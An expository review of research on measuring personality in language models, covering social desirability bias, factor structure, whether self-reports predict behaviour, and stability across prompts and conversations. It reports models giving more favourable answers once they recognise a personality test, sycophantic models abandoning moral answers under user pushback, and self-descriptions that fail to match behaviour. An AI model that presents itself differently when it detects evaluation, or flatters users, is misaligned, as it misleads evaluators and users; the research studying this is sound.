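Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs (2024)* traces the idea to the psychologist Allen Edwards, who in 1953 studied how the desirability of a trait affects people's willingness to claim it. Reverse-keyed items don't remove this bias, because someone who wants to make a good impression agrees with "is organised" and disagrees with "is careless", as a conscientious person would. In the equation above, the bias is included in θ, so even a perfectly balanced inventory would measure it as part of the trait.

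In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested for this bias by giving models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's scores depended heavily on whether it saw the items one at a time or twenty at a time.

| GPT-4's score | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
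| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the direction people usually prefer, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations. Rewording the items, shuffling them or changing the sampling temperature made little difference. The shift shrank to 0.54 standard deviations when the researchers reverse-keyed every item, so a tendency to agree may explain part of it but not all.

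Salecha and colleagues think models answer more favourably when the prompt shows that they are taking a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for PaLM 2 and 45 per cent for GPT-3.5. Another possible explanation is that later answers in a batch continue the character suggested by earlier ones. But telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items together, even when the prompt contained only one item and no earlier answers. Recognising the test therefore seems to be at least part of the cause.

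These models are old, and the size of the effect could be quite different in current ones. Among those tested, the newer and larger models usually shifted more. With ten items per prompt, Llama 2 shifted by 0.18 standard deviations and Llama 3 by 0.98.

Post-training seems to push self-descriptions the same way. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction-tuned models scored closer to the socially desirable end than base models did. This shift could still reflect a trait, since post-training may have changed how the models behave as well as how they describe themselves. The batch effect is harder to explain as a trait. With the same weights, GPT-4 scored 3.25 on conscientiousness in one format and 4.20 in the other, and the questionnaire doesn't show which score, if either, is accurate.

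### Whether models differ enough to compare

Critics also claim that models score too similarly for a personality scale to distinguish them. *AI Psychometrics*, an early study, described the BFI profiles of six English-language models as "surprisingly homogeneous". Zierahn and colleagues tested the claim with 244 models from 49 families.

Zierahn and colleagues first addressed the complaint that items about parties and messy rooms make no sense for a chatbot. This is a question of content validity, the degree to which a test's items adequately cover what the test is supposed to measure. Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2026) call it a cornerstone of test construction in *Human Expertise and Large Language Model Embeddings in the Content Validity Assessment*. Researchers usually establish it by having knowledgeable people rate each item, and Zierahn and colleagues assessed five candidate Big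 Five inventories this way. The original items, written for humans, didn't reach an adequate standard, but items adapted for language models could. They then gave the best inventory to all 244 models, and differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores.

This result is stronger evidence against the five factors because the items had been adapted. If the original wording had been the only problem, better wording should have revealed differences between models, but it revealed very few.

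Differences between models can be reproducible even if they account for a small share of the variance. On the BFI, GPT-5's conscientiousness score was 0.57 points higher than GPT-4o's, with standard deviations over 20 runs of .16 and .32. That gap is about seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it equals roughly three-quarters of a human standard deviation. Statistical significance alone proves little, though, because even a tiny difference becomes significant with enough runs. Because a model's response bias is fairly stable, a reproducible difference in scores may also be a difference in bias. The balanced keying makes this unlikely for GPT-5's lead in conscientiousness, but many other comparisons don't have that protection. The 3 per cent figure also depends on what else contributed to the total variance, such as differences between traits that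 all models share.

The best evidence that models have distinctive dispositions comes from outside personality testing. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected 74.9 million ratings from ten open-weight models, which rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, moral or masculine each word is. They split the variance in the ratings into the consensus about each word, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, the part specific to one model and one word, and noise. On average, 16.9 per cent of the variance was specific to a model and a word, ranging from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34.0 per cent for gender associations. In simulated data without such differences, this share never exceeded 0.033 per cent.

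A model's deviations from the consensus were also related across scales. Its deviations on 13 scales predicted its deviations on the remaining scale 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' deviations did.

This result is strong evidence against the claim that models are interchangeable, but weaker evidence against the claim that they hardly differ in the Big Five. The 16.9 per cent is a model-by-situation interaction, with words as the situations. It resembles an if-then profile, whereas a broad trait would show up as a difference in a model's overall level. The analysis counts that overall level as bias because, without reversed scales, it can't distinguish a model that finds everything exciting from one that tends to choose high numbers. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether a model's word ratings predict anything it does in conversation.

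### Looking for the five factors

Even if models' scores were unbiased and varied widely, the five factors might be the wrong way to organise them. To compare people and models on the same scale, psychologists would want measurement invariance, which means that two respondents with the same trait level have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If liking parties is a sign of extraversion in people but is unrelated to a model's other answers, a score of 4 on that item means different things for a person and a model.

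Sühr and colleagues tested the factor structure by giving the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models answered as each of 100 personas, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga, because most answers didn't vary at all without personas and factor analysis requires variation. In people, items for the same trait group together on one factor, and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items load on it with opposite signs. None of the three models showed this pattern, although GPT-4 partly separated the two kinds of item.

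They then used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst decides in advance which items belong to which factor and checks how well that arrangement reproduces the observed correlations. One common index of fit has a maximum of 1, and psychologists usually want at least .95. These are the results when each item had its own conversation:

| | Alpha | Fit of one factor per trait | Fit with three facets per trait | Fit of all five factors together |
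| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | .85 | .47 | .46 | .29 |
| GPT-3.5 | .70 | .51 | .39 | .24 |
| GPT-4 | .90 | .74 | .50 | .53 |
| People | .87 | .79 | .90 | .71 |

People's answers don't reach .95 either, so a low figure alone isn't disqualifying. The human figure for all five factors comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. The contrast is clearest in the third column, where dividing each trait into facets brings the human data close to an acceptable fit but makes the fit worse for GPT-4. When the analysis also includes a factor for the general tendency to agree, people's answers fit acceptably or nearly so, but the same analysis failed to reach any solution for the models. GPT-4's alpha was still higher than people's.

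A defender can object that 100 respondents are few for a 60-item test, and that practising yoga is weak evidence of how anxious someone is. Richer prompts produce more human-like results. *From Five Dimensions to Many* reports that models given real people's Big Five answers could fill in other psychological scales on those people's behalf, and that the correlations between the scales closely matched the human ones, with an R² above .88. Serapio-García and colleagues also found clearer factors in larger, instruction-tuned models. But these results come from models answering as many different personas, so they mostly show what models have learned about how traits correlate in people.

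The comparison across 244 models is more relevant to claims about the models themselves. In it, Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the five dimensions merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. Two measures that correlate at .92 share about 85 per cent of their variance, so a model's score on one of the four closely predicts its scores on the other three.

Post-training might be why the traits merge into one dimension. If it moves several traits towards the desirable end together, models that have had more of it, or a more effective version, will score higher on all of them. The merged dimension would then mostly measure how thoroughly a developer has turned a base model into an assistant. This is a guess, but it would explain the high correlations without assuming that warmth and orderliness are the same thing in a model. The models also differed so little that a single shared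 influence or a modest response bias could account for most of the result.

The problem extends beyond the Big Five. Münker, in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, gave six models a questionnaire on styles of humour, and none reproduced its four dimensions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns against concluding from such failures that there is nothing to measure. It cites researchers who inferred models' values from freely written text instead of ratings, and largely recovered the arrangement of values that psychologists find in people. The questionnaire format may therefore explain some of the missing structure.

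### The Tsimane

Psychologists have found a similar result in people. The Tsimane live by foraging and small-scale farming in the Bolivian Amazon, and most can't read. In *How universal is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues (2013) gave 632 of them a translation of the 44-item BFI and didn't find the five factors. Items meant to measure the same trait often correlated poorly with each other, and internal consistency (alpha) for neuroticism was only .37.

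One explanation was that people without schooling aren't used to rating themselves on scales, which would make the problem a habit of answering. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* offers some support for this, citing evidence that Big Five questionnaires are more reliable in countries with higher educational achievement and work less well outside the West when an interviewer asks the questions face to face. But Tsimane who had attended school or spoke Spanish fitted the five factors no better than the others. Tsimane people's ratings of their spouses didn't fit either, according to Live Science's *'Universal' Personality Traits Are Not, Study Finds*.

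Gurven and colleagues found two broad dimensions of personality among the Tsimane instead of the five factors. Prosociality combines parts of extraversion and agreeableness, and industriousness resembles conscientiousness. Both had alphas above .80, and both make sense in a small community where people depend on each other's help and work. Similarly, the absence of the five factors from models' answers is a reason to stop describing models by five scores, but it doesn't show that models have no stable dispositions.

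The parallel has limits, because there was independent evidence that the Tsimane differ from one another in lasting ways. In *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?*, van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues (2018) reanalysed Tsimane data and found that a single general factor captured much of the variation, similar to the merged dimension in models. Such a factor could just be a tendency to describe oneself favourably, but they interpreted it as social effectiveness because people's own ratings overlapped with their spouses' and the factor correlated with ratings of how socially engaged they were. A model's answers to a questionnaire can't provide that kind of support, even if the items are well balanced.

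## Whether a model's self-description predicts what it does

Researchers could check Tsimane people's self-ratings against their spouses' ratings. For a language model, the obvious outside check is its behaviour. If a model describes itself as cautious, it should take fewer risks than models that don't. If its self-description doesn't predict its behaviour, its trait scores are of little use to a company deciding what to let it do. But even people's self-descriptions predict their behaviour imperfectly, so a fair test has to start with how accurate those predictions are in people.

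### The human yardstick

Broad traits predict single behaviours weakly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* puts the usual upper limit at a correlation of about .20, below the .30 that Mischel gave in 1968. Stated intentions predict behaviour much better. The paper cites a 2001 review by Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner in which people's stated intentions correlated about .47 with their behaviour. A correlation of .20 accounts for 4 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, and one of .47 accounts for 22 per cent.

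Much of this difference comes from how many acts are measured. If single acts correlate .15 with one another, no measure of someone's general tendency can correlate above about .39 with one of them. A questionnaire that correlates .50 with the tendency will then correlate about .50 × .39, or .19, with a single act. The average of twenty acts reflects the tendency much better, so the same questionnaire would correlate about .44 with that average.

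A stated intention helps predict a specific behaviour because it is equally specific. Someone who says "I'll turn over cards carefully in this game" is reporting both a general attitude to risk and a reaction to this particular game, whereas a trait score covers only the general attitude. Trait scores are therefore better suited to predicting average behaviour across many situations, but most tests of language models have compared them with one task at a time.

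### The personality illusion

Han and colleagues gave six base models and their post-trained versions the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and keep working towards a goal. The post-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism, as they do in people, whereas the base models showed no reliable link between self-regulation and neuroticism. On questionnaires alone, post-training seemed to have given the models coherent personalities.

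The researchers then gave four tasks to twelve post-trained models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Behaviour | What the model had to do | What the researchers scored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-taking | Choose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and a bad one costs points and ends the game | Number of cards |
| Social bias | Assign words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | How far the choices favoured one group |
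| Honesty | Answer a factual question and rate its confidence, then rate its confidence in the same answer again | Whether confidence matched accuracy, and whether the two ratings matched |
| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma with yes or no, then answer again after a user gives the opposite opinion | Whether the answer changed |

Han and colleagues tested whether each model's trait scores predicted its behaviour in the direction that research on people suggests. Each model did the tasks under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repeated run. About 24 per cent of the links between trait scores and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the expected direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

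Chance would make only about 5 per cent of the links significant at the usual threshold, so the self-descriptions may have been somewhat related to behaviour. However, repeated runs of one model are similar enough to make such links look more certain than they are. The links that appeared followed no consistent pattern. Higher agreeableness predicted less sycophancy among the small models but more among the large ones. Only Qwen3 235B matched the direction of the links found in humans clearly more often than chance, at 82 per cent.

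Some of the mismatch could come from the expected directions, which Han and colleagues took from earlier research instead of giving people the same tasks. For example, the expectation that agreeable people are sycophantic rests partly on studies of how candidates flatter job interviewers, which is rather different from changing one's answer to a moral dilemma.

In another experiment, the researchers gave models an agreeable persona, using descriptions such as "agreeable, supportive, compassionate". They then tested how well the models' scores predicted whether they had received the persona. In the main estimate, an increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received the persona by about 50, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. Across three wordings of the persona, the effect on sycophancy ranged from slightly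 negative to slightly positive. A self-regulation persona similarly changed the models' self-descriptions but not their choices in the card game.

This is good evidence that a persona can change a questionnaire score without changing a behaviour that researchers expected to go with it. In some other studies, though, prompted traits did affect behaviour. A kind and supportive character also has no particular reason to give up a moral judgement when a user disagrees.

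### Asking about the behaviour itself

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by several of the same researchers, tests whether the Big Five were too broad for these tasks. It compares them with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to predict specific actions. According to this theory, people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel to do it, and how much control they think they have over it. Unlike Big Five items, questions based on the theory name the action and the setting.

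The researchers asked 11 models about a particular policy, such as relying on independent judgement or deferring when uncertain. The models then did the corresponding task in the same conversation, without being told to act consistently with their answers. The researchers ran each model under 27 combinations of settings with each of two contrasting policies, for about 54 runs per task. For each model, they correlated the answers with how closely the behaviour followed the policy, then averaged the correlations.

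| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Without the implicit bias task, the average in the same conversation was .40, within the range for people's intentions. The best Big Five traits reached only .06 or .07 on the same three tasks. Of 88 links between traits and tasks, three were significant, fewer than the four or five expected by chance.

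The Big Five failed much more clearly here than in the earlier study, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Half of each model's runs concerned one policy and half the other, so questions about a policy could predict differences between the two halves. Big Five items mention no policy and had no comparable difference to predict. The researchers intended this because they wanted to test the advantage of specific questions. The comparison with people is also loose, because the human figure of .47 describes differences between people, while the models' .40 describes differences between runs of a single model.

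The Big Five scores may also have been too noisy to predict much. The paper cites the high alphas that models reached under persona prompts as evidence that the scores are reliable, but the comparison used runs without personas. The average alpha in those runs ranged from .24 for extraversion to .72 for neuroticism, partly because GPT-4o mini hardly varied its answers.

### Common cause or priming

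A model's self-description can match its behaviour for two reasons. Some feature of the model or its settings may shape both, or the self-description may prime the behaviour. For example, a model that has just endorsed independent judgement may act independently in a later dilemma because the endorsement is still in its context window.

Putting the questions and the task in separate conversations distinguishes the two explanations, because the model can't see its earlier answers when it does the task. The correlation should remain if a common cause shapes both the answers and the behavior, but disappear if the answers were priming the behavior.

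For sycophancy, the correlation between self-description and behaviour fell from .47 to −.07 when behaviour was tested in a new conversation. The models' self-descriptions stayed fairly similar in the new conversations (.59), but their behaviour didn't. After answering questions about independent judgement, models almost never gave in to the user. Without those responses in view, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their answers in roughly 75 to 100 per cent of cases. A developer who asked one of these models about sycophancy and then tested it in the same chat would get a misleadingly reassuring result.

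The correlation for honesty mostly remained, which suggests a common cause. The average was .53, but few models were close to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations between .86 and .97, while seven others were at .15 or below. The two honesty policies also needed different measures of success, so part of the correlation could arise if models endorsed one policy more and happened to score higher on its measure. The paper treats this result as provisional.

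The strong negative correlation for implicit bias calls for even more caution. The researchers compare the models to people who try hard to suppress a bias but show it anyway, and suggest that safety training changed what models say more than the associations they learned. A simpler possible explanation is that a model makes the same stereotyped choices whatever the policy. It would then score badly at following a policy of unbiased sorting and well at following one of quick, intuitive sorting. If it also endorsed the unbiased policy more strongly, as most assistants presumably would, the correlation would be negative even though its behaviour never changed. When the researchers compared raw bias scores between matched pairs of runs, the link was only .16.

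Even if a model's answers about itself still correlate with its behaviour when the two are measured in separate conversations, the correlation needn't come from a lasting trait. The conversations shared a system prompt and a temperature, and either could have influenced both the answers and the behaviour.

To test whether the models lacked a definite character that lasted from one conversation to the next, the researchers gave them 30 detailed personas. The personas made self-descriptions more consistent between conversations in 75 per cent of the combinations of model and task. But they didn't restore the link between self-descriptions and behaviour in any model that had lost it, and for honesty the correlation fell further, to .38. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link overall, with or without personas.

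### Advice that contradicts the self-description

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested the advice that models give to users, which is much closer to what chatbots usually do than card games or word-sorting tasks. They took 260 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from research on emotional intelligence, kept 155, and reworded each as a claim about giving advice. For example, "I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that someone who is upset should try to see the other person's side.

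Gemini 3 then wrote 16 dilemmas for each statement, with one action that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. Three people checked every dilemma, and 2,262 remained. Ten other people said which action they preferred. The researchers asked 25 models for a short recommendation 20 times per dilemma, and another model recorded which action each reply favoured. In one dilemma, a sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking.

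Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-descriptions with their advice only on dilemmas where fewer than 70 per cent of people agreed, because a model may have good reason to depart from its usual tendency when one answer is plainly right. All 25 models rated their own impulsiveness below the midpoint of the scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models with higher self-ratings on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice.

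The first of these findings is weaker evidence against the self-descriptions than their failure to predict which models are more impulsive. How often a model recommends the impulsive action depends on how tempting the dilemmas make it, so a rate above half doesn't correspond to any particular point on a rating scale. A mismatch in breadth can't easily explain the failure to predict, because the statements closely matched the dilemmas and the researchers averaged over many dilemmas. But that failure was shown only for forced choices, since the prompt made the models choose one action when they would often have recommended both.

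### Questionnaires against the replies models favour

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, avoided forced recommendations by measuring the probability a model assigns to different replies. They used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how closely the replies resembled their own thinking. A reply counted as an expression of a trait if its ratings had a correlation of at least .30 with people's scores on that trait.

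For each of eight open models, Song and colleagues calculated

score for a trait = average over requests of the average log P(reply | request)

where the inner average covers the replies that express the trait. They then ranked the five traits by this score and compared the ranking with the one from a questionnaire.

| Average rank correlation | Big Five | Ten basic values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long and short questionnaires | .77 | .74 |
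| Probabilities and long questionnaire | .26 | .31 |
| Probabilities and short questionnaire | .11 | .28 |

The Big Five correlations for single models ranged from −.50 to .90 with the long questionnaire. A correlation based on ranking only five traits is unstable, since swapping the top and bottom traits lowers it from 1 to −.60. The average gap is more reliable, and the ten values show a similar gap.

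Raw log probabilities are an imperfect measure of personality because every additional word makes a reply less probable, whatever trait it expresses. But the gap remained when Song and colleagues corrected for length. The replies weren't implausible for these models either. When the researchers mixed the five prepared replies with ten the model had written itself, the most probable prepared reply typically ranked fourth out of fifteen. People's questionnaire scores also predicted which replies they identified with, even for people whose data hadn't been used to work out the links, so the replies measure something related to the questionnaires, at least in people.

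The same study suggests that models may look coherent on a questionnaire because they can recognize which trait each item measures. On an index of recognition with a maximum of 1, they scored .83 for items on the 44-item BFI but only .09 for the replies. The trait an item measured accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in a model's BFI item scores, but for no more of the variance in the reply probabilities than expected by chance. Agreeableness is easier to recognize in an item that mentions "a forgiving nature" than in a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

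Song and colleagues tested this explanation by rewriting the items, so that "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". With the new wording, the figure fell from 49 per cent to 24, the pattern weakened in all eight models, and the agreement with reply probabilities rose. So at least part of the coherence came from recognising trait words. The effect was less certain for the values questionnaire, where five of the eight models showed it.

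Questionnaire answers and reply probabilities also diverged when the researchers told models to answer as, for example, an elderly or a left-wing person. The changes in the models' questionnaire values resembled real differences between groups in the European Social Survey, but the changes in their reply probabilities didn't. On an index where 1 means the same pattern of change and 0 means no relation, the longer values questionnaire averaged .60 and the reply probabilities −.03. The models evidently encoded information about what such people tend to value, but this information didn't make them favour the corresponding replies.

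### From a failed self-report to a missing trait

A weak link between self-report and behaviour could mean that the trait doesn't exist, that the task doesn't call for it, or that the self-report is inaccurate, just as people can misjudge their own personalities. Most of the experiments above can't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show that models have no traits.

The correlations within single models are especially poor evidence of whether self-description predicts behavior. If a model describes itself as honest in every run and is equally honest in every run, its self-description is accurate, but the correlation between self-description and honesty is zero or undefined because neither varies. A trait that comes from fixed weights is the same in all 54 runs, so it can't explain differences between them.

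If a model's self-ratings measure traits, models with higher scores should behave differently from models with lower ones. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* also makes this comparison. Models that rated themselves more neurotic turned over fewer cards (standardised coefficient .63), as one would expect from people. But models that rated themselves more open showed more implicit bias, the opposite of the human pattern. The other six links between self-ratings and behaviour weren't significant.

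Eleven models are too few to establish whether self-descriptions predict behaviour. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about .60 to be significant. If the true correlation were .20, as it is in people, researchers would need roughly 190 models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, far more than the 25 in the study of advice. We would therefore expect a null result in comparisons between models even if their self-reports were as informative as people's.

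Some evidence also suggests that models have stable behaviour that their self-reports don't capture. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that, on dilemmas that divided people evenly, a typical model gave the same recommendation on a given dilemma more than 90 per cent of the time, though this doesn't show consistency across different dilemmas. Ten models from different families also agreed with one another at least 83 per cent of the time, so much of this consistency doesn't distinguish one model from another.

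The strongest evidence against broad traits in these studies comes from Song and colleagues' reply probabilities, because they don't depend on self-report. A model that favoured an agreeable reply in one situation was no more likely to favour agreeable replies in others. But reply probabilities also reflect wording, and even in people's ratings of the same replies, the value a reply expressed accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variance. The study could easily have missed a small but real tendency in the models.

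### Whether the vocabulary is at fault

A defender of model traits can still object that all these studies asked about human traits. "Agreeable" describes a group of behaviours that go together in people, such as trusting others, lending things and avoiding quarrels. If warmth, compliance and frankness combine differently in a chatbot, an agreeableness score will mix unrelated tendencies and predict none of them well, even if the chatbot is consistently warm or consistently compliant. Researchers have begun to test this objection with questionnaire items written for models.

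The objection may explain the Big Five results, but it doesn't explain the results for sycophancy. Those questions asked directly about the behaviour being tested, in words that suited a chatbot, yet the answers did not predict what the model did in a new conversation. A better vocabulary might help researchers identify which tendencies models have, but they would still have to check a model's answers about those tendencies against its behaviour.

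## How stable model behaviour is across prompts, conversations and languages

In the sycophancy experiment, whether several models stood by their answers or gave in to the user depended on whether earlier questions about independent judgement were still in the conversation. Such a change counts against a trait if the thing that changed should not affect the behaviour. People may be frank with friends and guarded with strangers because the company differs, but if someone's frankness changed with the order of the questions on a form, we would suspect that the form was a poor measure of it.

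### Four kinds of change

Researchers test how stable a model's behaviour is by repeating a prompt exactly, rewording or reordering questions, changing the conversation or situation, and changing the language.

| What changes | Likely source of a difference in people | Likely source of a difference in a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Measurement error, such as a lapse of attention | Random sampling, or an update to the weights |
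| Wording or order | Mostly measurement error | Sensitivity to irrelevant features of the text, or the influence of earlier answers |
| Conversation or situation | Mostly real responsiveness, which can form an if-then profile | Real responsiveness, or a switch to playing another character |
| Language | Imperfect translation, or the norms that go with a language | The same two, plus differences between the texts the model learned from in each language |

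A trait should survive repetition, rewording and reordering, but its level can change with the situation, as it does in people.

A model can therefore fail in two ways. In a hypothetical example, two models each reply to a user whose father has just died and to a user who wants train times, and a judge rates the warmth of each reply from 0 to 10. Each request comes in three wordings with the same meaning.

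| | Bereaved user | Train times | Difference between averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 8, 9, 8 | 4, 5, 4 | 4 |
| Model B | 9, 4, 8 | 8, 3, 7 | 1 |

The two models have almost the same overall average (6.3 and 6.5) and standard deviation (2.1 and 2.2). But model A's warmth depends on who is asking, while model B's depends mostly on the phrasing. Model B's warmth therefore varies too much with irrelevant changes in wording and too little with relevant changes in the situation. A single figure for "instability" would not show this difference, so researchers have to vary the wording and the situation separately.

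### Asking again

Models usually give similar answers when the same prompt is repeated. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire in 50 separate conversations. For five of them, the standard deviation of the scores averaged only 2 to 4 per cent of the mean. Across all conditions, nearly a third of the items got the same answer all 50 times.

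Results over longer periods are more mixed. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* summarises a study from the University of Novi Sad in which Llama 3 and GPT-4o answered questionnaires more consistently over time than GPT-4 and Gemini. Unannounced model updates between sessions could explain some of the difference.

Sampling temperature can also shift questionnaire scores. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave the 60-item BFI-2 to six small models at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. As the temperature rose, neuroticism scores fell (r = −.59) and extraversion scores rose (r = .50), while the other three traits showed no significant trend. The researchers recorded only one answer per item at each setting, and answers became less stable above a temperature of about 0.5. Random answers on a 1-to-5 scale average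 3 for every trait, so a trend across such high temperatures may reflect increasingly random answers rather than a change of character.

### Rewording and reordering

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues ran the largest test of wording and order in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, a 2026 AI conference paper. They collected more than two million questionnaire answers from 29 models. Most of the experiments used 23 open models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The other six, including two Claude models, appeared only in an experiment on reasoning.

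The models answered the 44-item BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The researchers shuffled the items into 250 orders, used 100 paraphrases of each item, and calculated how much a model's answers to the same item varied across runs. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points.

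A model that answers 4 nine times in ten and 5 once has a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 1.41 for a model that picks all five numbers equally often. If the items vary independently, a trait score that averages nine items with a standard deviation of 0.3 each will vary by only 0.1, which is small compared with a typical difference of about 0.7 between people. The score will vary more if one early answer shifts many later ones in the same direction, because those errors won't cancel.

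That is a risk here, because question order affected the answers only when earlier answers stayed in the context window. At temperature 0, a question asked in its own conversation gets the same answer wherever it comes in the sequence. The order effect therefore comes from earlier answers influencing later ones, like the priming in the sycophancy experiment.

The influence of earlier answers also varied with model size. Tosato and colleagues compared runs that kept the earlier questions and answers in view with runs that didn't. Keeping them greatly increased the variation in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion weights, but reduced it in the four larger models. Perhaps large models stay consistent with the character their first answers describe, which is much the same in every run, whereas small models continue accidental patterns such as a row of 4s. Four models are too few to be confident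 that size is the reason. Those four were also more sensitive to paraphrasing than to reordering alone, which wasn't reliably true of the smaller ones.

Writing out reasoning before answering usually made models' answers less consistent, even though the models tended to assign higher probabilities to the answers they gave. The experiment used a temperature of 0.6, so the reasoning could differ between runs. If the reasoning in one run leads to a 4, the model will almost certainly answer 4, but the reasoning in another run may lead to a 2. A model's confidence in its final answer therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it would give that answer again.

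Persona prompts changed the trait scores as expected, with antisocial and schizophrenia personas raising the undesirable traits. A Buddhist monk persona made answers less variable, while the schizophrenia persona made them more variable. Some of the differences in consistency may come from the limits of the scale, since answers close to 1 or 5 have less room to vary. Tosato and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the larger models' apparent stability, because those models also gave more extreme answers.

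The researchers also rewrote the items to suit language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, so items that make no sense for a chatbot aren't the main cause of the variation.

The evidence from Tosato and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. All their results are questionnaire ratings, and no group of people answered the same questions in 250 orders for comparison. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) does compare models with people, and reports that models' scores were less stable than people's when the researchers repeated or reworded the questions.

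### Longer conversations

A model can keep describing itself in the same way while its behaviour changes. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models hold long conversations in character and measured both their self-reports and observers' ratings of what they wrote. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, self-report scores for strong personas rose by only 0.20 points, while observer ratings of the same personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona. The two scales may not be comparable, but only the observer ratings show the persona fading. This is probably because the persona prompt stays in the context window, so a model can still describe the character accurately after it has largely stopped acting in character.

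Self-reports sometimes drift, though. In the experiment with simulated patients, symptom scores rose in four of five models over nine exchanges of neutral conversation. Researchers can also track this kind of drift in a model's internal activations.

Neither experiment shows whether characters keep their rank order. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) tested this by having models play many characters, hold conversations on different topics, and then answer a questionnaire about values. The characters' rank order was less stable than people's in every model. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so newer ones may do better. The result also concerns how well a model keeps characters distinct, which may differ from how stable its default behaviour is.

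### Places and life events

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether questionnaire answers change with a described situation. Four models and two agent frameworks, which let a model work through a task in several steps, took the 60-item short form of the NEO inventory. They took it again after a prompt placed them in one of six locations, such as a bar, a workplace or a vehicle, or told them they were going through one of six life events, such as marriage, divorce or losing a job.

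Each trait has 12 items, so scores run from 12 to 60. When GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score fell in a new location, it typically fell by about two points. Divorce lowered its extraversion by 10.3 points and raised its neuroticism by 11.6, or nearly one step on every item. AutoGen, one of the agent frameworks, also used GPT-4o-mini, but its conscientiousness score dropped by almost 20 points in several locations. The weights were the same, so the software and instructions around them probably made the difference, which is another reason to attribute traits to a whole configuration.

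Yu and colleagues conclude that models often reproduce the direction of human personality change but exaggerate its size. Their own figures for divorce contradict the claim about direction. In the human data, neuroticism fell slightly after a divorce and conscientiousness rose slightly, while GPT-4o-mini's scores moved the other way on both. The sizes are also hard to compare, because a standard deviation in people reflects differences between individuals, while in a model it presumably reflects differences between nearly identical runs. A very small standard deviation between runs would explain how Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion could fall by 18.5 standard deviations.

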